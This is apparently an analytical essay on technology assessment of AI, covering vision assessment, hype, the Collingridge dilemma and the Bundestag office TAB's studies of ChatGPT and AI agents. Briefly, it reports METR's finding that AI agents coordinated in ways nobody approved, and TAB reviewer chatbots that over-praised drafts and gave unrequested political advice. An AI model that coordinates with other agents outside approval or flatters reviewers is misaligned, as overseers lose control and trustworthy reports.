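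This is clearly better than reading documents alone, but it has a weakness. Lösch writes that researchers can always find the four functions in visions that have an effect. If so, the functions describe success without explaining it, and a fair test would need visions that failed. Hausstein and Lösch admit that it remains unclear why some visions gain power and others do not, and that the method has been "blind" to how visions become entangled with shifting power in the wider economy. They add that they do not use "effectiveness" to mean cause and effect. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether changing a vision would change a technology. Lösch also reports that hardly anyone could demonstrate a direct success from earlier attempts to steer innovation with official guiding visions.

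### Helping to write the visions

In *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) argue that TA researchers help shape visions of the future by studying them, whether they intend to or not, and should therefore reflect on their own influence. In *Transformatives Vision Assessment*, Frey and Schneider go further and want researchers to shape visions deliberately to promote sustainability and democracy. They assume that alternative visions can lead to alternative developments.

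This "transformative" vision assessment has an indirect and a direct form. In the indirect form, researchers widen the range of visions and discuss them with the groups concerned, who can then use the results. In the direct form, they also try to put a vision into practice, for example in a real-world laboratory, where researchers and residents test a change together. Frey and Schneider propose forming partnerships with trade unions and environmental groups, and helping people who rarely get to describe their own future, such as employees and patients. One of their examples is a social media platform run as a public service. They argue that people can criticise such a concrete proposal more constructively than an abstract goal like "strengthening democracy".

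Proponents of transformative vision assessment want researchers to state their values openly, which partly answers the old complaint about false neutrality. But an institute that has developed a vision with a trade union is badly placed to judge it afterwards. TAB could hardly work this way because it needs the consent of every parliamentary group. ITAS has more freedom because the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation, gives it basic funding that it can use to set its own agenda. So far, the case for transformative vision assessment rests more on argument than on demonstrated results.

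### Karafyllis's critique

In *Facts or fiction?*, the philosopher Nicole Karafyllis (2009) questioned early on whether vision assessment was suitable for TA. She raised methodological, anthropological and ethical objections, with examples from nanotechnology, human doping and social neuroscience. Most damagingly, she argues that vision assessment is closely related to the scenario techniques from which its supporters distinguish it, and that it depends heavily on "pop science", a mixture of science and popular writing. If she is right, TA gives such material undeserved scientific respectability.

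The two methods use an imagined future for different purposes, which is the best reply to the first point. A scenario-builder asks what would follow if that future came true, while a vision assessor treats it as evidence about the people who imagine it now. A vision from pop science can still do harm. Heil and colleagues found that even unrealistic visions can influence funding, so if a ministry funds research because of a bestseller, somebody should examine the book.

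The reply justifies studying such visions, but it doesn't settle which ones deserve attention. Sand, who is sympathetic to hermeneutic TA, observes that researchers have mostly studied the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the northern hemisphere. He retells a story from 1977, when about a thousand enthusiasts met in a Los Angeles museum to hear about space colonies while laid-off workers stood outside with signs reading "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers also had an idea of the future, but no research field developed around it. Frey and Schneider concede that choosing a prominent vision as a topic can by itself strengthen it. Karafyllis's worry remains justified on this point and applies equally to AI, where a few companies produce most of the best-known visions.

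### AI strategies and the hype around ChatGPT

Jascha Bareis, formerly of ITAS and now at the University of Fribourg, has done the most relevant work on AI. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), he and the communication researcher Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, invoked international competition, and offered political leadership as the way to cope. But the societies they hoped to build with AI differed considerably, in line with each country's politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring these futures about by spending large sums on them, which makes other paths harder to take.

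Vision assessment is most useful in cases like this. Someone who believes that AI will arrive in one particular form whatever anyone does will see little point in debating it, but the comparison shows that governments using the same language of inevitability were choosing different futures. It can't show how much those governments would have spent without that language, because they also had commercial and military reasons to invest.

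The more recent study, *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis 2026), concerns chatbots. Bareis examined company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent figures in Silicon Valley, and articles in the *New York Times*. According to the preprint, the newspaper articles date from between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and August 2024. He found that privileged "hypers" and excited media coverage drove the hype together, and that the public and politicians responded to it and carried it further.

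*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) draws on his work to analyse claims about artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. It argues that hype gives the impression that a window of opportunity is closing fast, which makes investors and governments afraid of missing out. This would affect TA directly, because a minister who thinks the window is closing will not want to wait for a study. But the paper also accepts that hype sometimes leads to a breakthrough, so the hype about a technology is not enough to judge what it can do.

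Maximilian Roßmann, who has also written on vision assessment, emphasises a different cause. In Maastricht University's *Why ChatGPT has generated so much hype*, he says that ChatGPT drew attention mainly because everyone could try it. He had it turn his research papers into punk-rock songs. Nanotechnology was very different in this respect, because nobody could try out a nanorobot. ChatGPT's users could compare the promises with what it did, and many kept using it. The three kinds of text that Bareis studied do not directly measure how well the chatbots worked, so his study can explain how the excitement spread but not how much of it the chatbots deserved.

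### Grunwald on the "dominance" of AI

In the 2026 interview, Frigo asked what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI". Grunwald objected to the phrase, and his answer is itself a short vision assessment.

1. AI consists of algorithms, software and data. It calculates, and has neither a will nor intentions.
2. Something without a will cannot seize control. If AI seems to dominate, people have handed their decisions over to it and stopped thinking for themselves.
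3. People design AI for purposes such as profit, security and competitive advantage. Those who steer its development, above all the companies of Silicon Valley, are the ones who dominate.
4. Anyone who blames the technology forgets these companies, which can then avoid responsibility.

He concludes that technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt, is "the ideology of the powerful".

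The third premise is well founded, because companies decide what to build, whom to sell it to and when to release it. The fourth is plausible, but it describes a risk rather than a necessary result, since some people warn of AI taking control precisely because they want governments to restrain the companies. The second premise is the weakest. It assumes that control can pass to a machine only if people give it away or the machine wants it, but software without a will can still do things that its makers neither intended nor permitted, and they may be unable to stop it in time. The company would still be responsible if this happened, so Grunwald could drop the second premise and keep his main point about power.

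### Whose interest, and is it true?

Vision assessment can show who benefits from a claim about the future, but not whether the claim is false. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. With AI, judging claims by who benefits gives contradictory results, because a company may gain from two incompatible claims. Saying that its systems will soon be immensely powerful may attract investors, while saying that they are ordinary tools may discourage regulation.

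ITA wrote the brief *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) with ITAS for the Austrian parliament and updated it in November 2024. Citing Bareis and Katzenbach, the brief asks whether the hype about AI comes more from the story told about it than from what the technology can do. It then describes the fear that self-improving, perhaps conscious machines could surpass people in everything and replace them, and the fantasy that such machines would be hostile. It concludes that "we are still far away" from these developments at the current state of research.

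This conclusion is a forecast, and the question about hype doesn't support it. ÖAW-ITA give no timescale or source for it, and they cover very different possibilities in one sentence. A machine could outperform people without being conscious, and could cause great harm without being hostile. They are more careful about nearer dangers, warning that criminals could use generative AI to write malicious code in thousands of slightly different versions or to tailor fraud to millions of individuals. Members of parliament could use these warnings, because ÖAW-ITA identify who might do what and by which means.

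In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents had coordinated with one another in ways that nobody had approved. This counts against Grunwald's second premise, and against reading "far away" in the Austrian brief to mean that people would keep control of AI systems as long as the systems were not hostile. It does not refute the brief's sentence as written, because it does not show that the agents were conscious or hostile. It also does not weaken Grunwald's point about corporate responsibility, since a company had built the agents and set them to work.

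## Whether assessment can keep pace with AI

Researchers can study a vision of the future for years without it becoming outdated. But members of parliament also ask how existing AI systems are affecting schools, jobs or public debate, and companies may have replaced those systems by the time researchers can answer. TA researchers have worried about bad timing since long before AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

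The British scholar David Collingridge set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His argument runs as follows.

1. Early in its development a technology is easy to change, because few people depend on it and little money has gone into any one design.
2. At that point nobody knows its consequences reliably.
3. The knowledge comes later, mostly from watching people use the technology.
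4. By then change is slow and expensive, because companies have invested, users have formed habits and other products rely on the design.
5. Sensible control requires knowledge and the power to change things at the same time, so there is never a good moment for it.

Grunwald rejects the sharp division between early and late, which he calls "a theoretically constructed artifact". In the interview by Grunwald and Frigo, he argues that knowledge grows gradually and that TA has methods suited to each stage. While a technology is little more than an idea, researchers can clarify terms and study visions. When its uses become visible, they can write scenarios and compare policies. Once engineers are discussing specific designs, constructive TA and RRI become possible. For example, whether to allow nanoparticles that keep food fresh is a concrete question about labelling and consumer protection,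 and answering it does not require speculation about the distant future.

This is a good reply to the view that TA must choose between guesswork and hindsight, but it answers only part of the dilemma. TA can be useful at every stage without always being able to steer the technology, and Grunwald concedes that in the early stages the lack of knowledge "fully applies". He also points out that TA works in practice. This proves that institutes complete studies, but not that the studies arrive in time, which requires the middle stage to last longer than it takes to carry out a study and act on it.

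When Frigo asks about fast technologies, Grunwald acknowledges that reflection "simply needs time", because people have to weigh alternatives and look for criteria they can justify. He says that if innovation kept accelerating, TA would always come too late and society might slowly lose its capacity to reflect on technology, though he adds that this is not a prediction. It is still a large concession, because it makes his answer to Collingridge depend on how fast technology develops.

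AI has already shortened the middle stage. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 about 100 million people were using it each month. But a company that trains new models every few months can correct them every few months, which the owner of a nuclear reactor can't do. Changing AI may therefore remain easier than Collingridge expected, even though knowledge about it goes out of date faster.

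### Ten weeks for ChatGPT

TAB's fastest work on AI is a fair test of Grunwald's concession. According to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023), the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB on 10 February 2023 to examine ChatGPT and similar systems, with a focus on education. The committee published the result ten weeks later, on 21 April.

Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, explains how TAB saved time. It commissioned no outside expert opinions, and Albrecht relied mainly on published literature and two online workshops with other TA researchers, the first held nine days before the formal commission. Little academic work on ChatGPT existed outside computer science, so he drew more than usual on social networks and online media. He aimed more to collect a lot of knowledge and critical questions quickly than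 to establish firm evidence. With a few exceptions, he stopped adding information on 24 March.

Albrecht found that language models could partly automate work with text and program code, including in sectors that computers had hardly affected. Their answers were often false, and they were hard to check because they were well written and came without sources. He therefore thought people could use the models responsibly only where they could judge the results or where factual accuracy mattered less. He expected more disinformation and fraud, and more inequality between people who could use the systems well and those who could not. Teachers hoped for relief from routine work but feared cheating and a loss of basic skills. He also warned that a few wealthy companies increasingly controlled development while public research institutions lost importance.

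OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, in the middle of this work. Albrecht covered it where he could, but his commission focused on the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had also published no technical details of the new model, so his table of large language models has question marks for GPT-4's size, number of layers and training data. More time would not have filled these gaps, because only OpenAI had the figures.

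The study's account of ChatGPT's weaknesses soon became dated. Chatbots now routinely search the web and cite sources, for instance. Its warning about a few companies controlling development has held up much better. TAB kept pace with ChatGPT by doing less than a full assessment. Albrecht left out most of the usual options for action because he thought the technology was too new and was changing too quickly for them, and he listed questions for further debate instead.

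Parliament at least received the study when it needed it. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) describes it as the basis for a public committee session with experts, scheduled for 26 April. The public was interested too. KIT-Bibliothek's *Monatsstatistik Mai 2023* (2023), a summary from the library that hosts TAB's publications, lists 141,537 downloads of the study in May alone, but only 1,487 views of its catalogue page. Many readers probably followed a direct link to the file, and automated programs may also have fetched it, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of readers.

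Nobody has traced a law, a funding decision or a vote to the study. This is partly because the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act and Germany's federal states run the schools, so the committee could discuss teaching with ChatGPT but not regulate it.

The study was quick partly because it belonged to a monitoring project on AI in education that TAB already had under way. That project was still running when TAB published its activity report in May 2026, and TAB expected to complete it that year. Parliament received a provisional answer after ten weeks but will have waited more than three years for the full one.

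### AI agents and the parliamentary timetable

TAB noticed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, fairly early. Since 2013 it has run a horizon-scanning programme that describes new developments in briefs of about ten pages. One of the 18 briefs from 2024 and 2025 covers "large action models", agents that combine fixed rules with neural networks and operate websites and other software by themselves. TAB expected them to make computers easier to use, but saw considerable problems with data protection, trust and regulation.

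A study takes longer. On 24 June 2026 the research committee approved a work programme that includes a study of the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB reports that parliamentary groups and committees made about 50 proposals, from which the programme takes three full projects and nine short studies. TAB will carry these out one after another until the end of 2027. In July it was still preparing to invite bids for the expert opinions. If the work on agents comes late in the programme, the Bundestag will receive it about 18 months after the committee's approval.

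AI companies work to a much shorter timetable. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model released on 18 November was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. Even at a much slower rate, the large developers will replace their models several times before the end of 2027. The unapproved coordination between agents that METR described in August took place in July 2026, only weeks after the committee's decision.

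Most of this delay comes from parliament's schedule rather than from how fast researchers write. The Bundestag chooses topics in rounds, and the twelve it had selected by July 2024 filled TAB's programme into 2026. A subject that became urgent between rounds had to wait for the next one unless the committee made an exception, as it did for ChatGPT. Elections add to the delay. After the early election of February 2025, the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September, and then had to deal with a backlog of finished reports, which faster writing would only have lengthened.

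A study of agents that appears in 2027 could still be useful if it concentrates on questions that change slowly, such as who pays when an agent orders the wrong goods and whether a public authority may let an agent answer citizens' applications. These questions will matter whichever model is current. A detailed account of what agents can do would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

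### Shorter studies

TAB has responded to the demand for speed mainly with TA-Kompakt, a series of short studies that began in January 2025. TAB acknowledges that they are reduced in scope and depth. One covers deepfakes, which are artificial images, videos or voices that make real people appear to do or say things they never did. It finds that the technology has developed rapidly since the first deepfakes appeared in 2017 and causes harm in many areas, though it is also useful in teaching and entertainment. The study examines gaps in the law and discusses what governments, engineers and civil society could do about them.

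TAB presented this study to the committee in December 2025 and published it on 2 March 2026, according to the news list in TAB's *Digital society and economy*. The time between presentation and publication was roughly as long as the whole ChatGPT study took. A shorter text takes less time to research but still has to go through the parliamentary procedure.

How much a study loses by being short depends on its subject. In *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment*, Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues (2025) name credibility, usefulness to decision-makers and legitimacy as the three conditions for successful policy advice. Usefulness includes arriving at the right time, so a thorough report that comes too late is a poor one by the field's own standard. But credibility depends on a balanced treatment of different scientific views, and with fewer outside experts, errors and missing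 options are more likely to go unnoticed. This risk is probably acceptable for deepfakes, since a small team can look for gaps in existing law. AI agents are harder to assess in a short study because they may act in banking, medicine and public administration, each with its own rules and specialists.

A short study of AI goes out of date as quickly as a long one, so TAB would gain more from short studies if it revised them regularly. Jahnel and colleagues mention a model for this, the "living review", whose authors keep adding new research to an existing summary, possibly with the help of AI.

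### Generative AI as an assistant

AI might speed up TA itself as well as the technologies it assesses. Jahnel and colleagues see possible uses in searching the literature, analysing documents, generating ideas and producing texts and images. TAB has tested some of these uses, and *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials.

In one project, researchers looking for trends in infrastructure used machine learning to sort more than 1.2 million newspaper articles and social media posts into topics, then had generative AI summarise the topics. This revealed gaps in their manual search and helped them check its interim results. But it also produced false results, and the source material was unbalanced, so checking took a lot of time.

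In the other trial, they set up three chatbots to review draft reports as a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a "societal sounding board" that represented the public. They tested them in Bern in October 2025 with colleagues from other European parliamentary TA offices. The chatbots were good at finding repetition and statements based more on hype than on events. They also overlooked things, praised the text too much and made political recommendations that nobody had asked for. Some participants thought using them took more time than it saved.

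Mehler and colleagues conclude that AI saves time on small, repetitive tasks such as translation, and on some intermediate steps in larger studies. It has saved no significant time overall in more complex uses, because people have to check the results. The trials were small and used the tools of 2025, and better models may need less checking. TAB's rules would still limit the gain. Its November 2025 guidelines (TAB 2025) make the human authors fully responsible for everything they use, require them to disclose their use of AI, and forbid them to let it decide on the quality of expert opinions, bids or reports.

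### Could AI do the assessment itself?

Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool but says that it can only simulate TA. In the interview he gives three reasons, which match his three dimensions of TA, and then adds a fourth, the lack of traceability.

Results from 2026 contradict his argument about anticipation, which is that AI can only extend patterns found in old data, while people can also think against the data. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis, so a system that only extended patterns in the literature would have kept relying on it. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the proof. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models found the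 core of a separate refutation without human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI. After these results, the statement by Jahnel and colleagues in February 2025 that nobody should expect abstraction or logical problem-solving from language models is also out of date.

This does not make AI reliable at forecasting social change. Nobody can check in advance whether parents will let a care robot look after their children, the way a computer can check a proof line by line. But people face the same difficulty, so it is no reason to think that only people can anticipate consequences.

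On managing complexity, Grunwald argues that AI ranks relevance by how often something appears in the data, whereas early warning depends on weak signals. This worry is reasonable when AI is used to count topics in a million newspaper articles and posts, but it fits other uses less well. The chatbots in Bern identified claims that were popular but poorly supported, and when AI produces a new proof, that proof is not in the data.

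Grunwald is right about inclusion, and better models will not change that. A chatbot standing in for the public can suggest what a hospital patient might object to, and TAB may write a better report as a result, but the patient still has not been heard. A good election forecast does not replace the election, and if people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, an accurate guess at their opinion does not satisfy that right either.

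Grunwald objects that nobody can trace an AI system's results back to its input data, so nobody can judge their quality. But readers can often check a result without knowing how its author arrived at it, as the computer-checked proof shows. By Grunwald's own account, TA results are chains of if-then statements with disclosed assumptions, and a reader can test such a chain whoever wrote it. Finding what the author left out is much harder, because someone who knows the subject has to go through the sources again. The objection therefore doesn't rule out AI-written assessments, but the need to check for omissions means they would save less time than their speed suggests.

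### What parliament could do with a faster study

Even if TAB could deliver an accurate study immediately, the Bundestag would have limited means of acting on it. Grunwald's examples of successful steering were research funding and regulation. American AI companies do not depend on German research money, and the Bundestag cannot tell them how to train a model or when to release it. It cannot even make them explain their models to TAB, as the question marks in Albrecht's table illustrate.

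Albrecht thought in 2023 that rules shared by several countries, such as the planned AI Act, were especially suitable. The Act has since become law and applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems or models on the European market. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission supervises compliance with these duties, so the Bundestag can influence them only indirectly, mainly through the German government. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

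European law can work quickly when an authority is willing to use it. At the end of March 2023, while Albrecht was finishing his study, the Italian data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in Italy, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages properly. OpenAI, though based abroad, wanted access to the Italian market. It added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and the service returned about a month later. As in the case of the Austrian employment algorithm, a suspected breach of existing law was enough for the authority to act, and it did not have to wait for anyone to assess the wider consequences.

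Germany also keeps control over many uses of AI. The Bundestag can decide what federal authorities may delegate to an agent, what employers may do with the data an agent collects, and how much money and staff the German supervisory authorities receive. TAB has set a similar rule in its own guidelines, which for now exclude AI tools that act for staff through password-protected accounts. TAB will reconsider this when methods of human oversight have improved. It did not need a finished study of agents to make this rule, and it can change the rule whenever it learns more. Collingridge recommended decisions of this sort, which are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

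Rules on use can't protect Germans from a model that causes harm from abroad, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Protecting them would take an international body with power over developers. Grunwald tells Frigo that no global body observes technological progress as a whole and has a mandate to act on what it finds. He says a worldwide TA study would therefore have no powerful recipient and would need other ways to pass on its results, which he does not specify.
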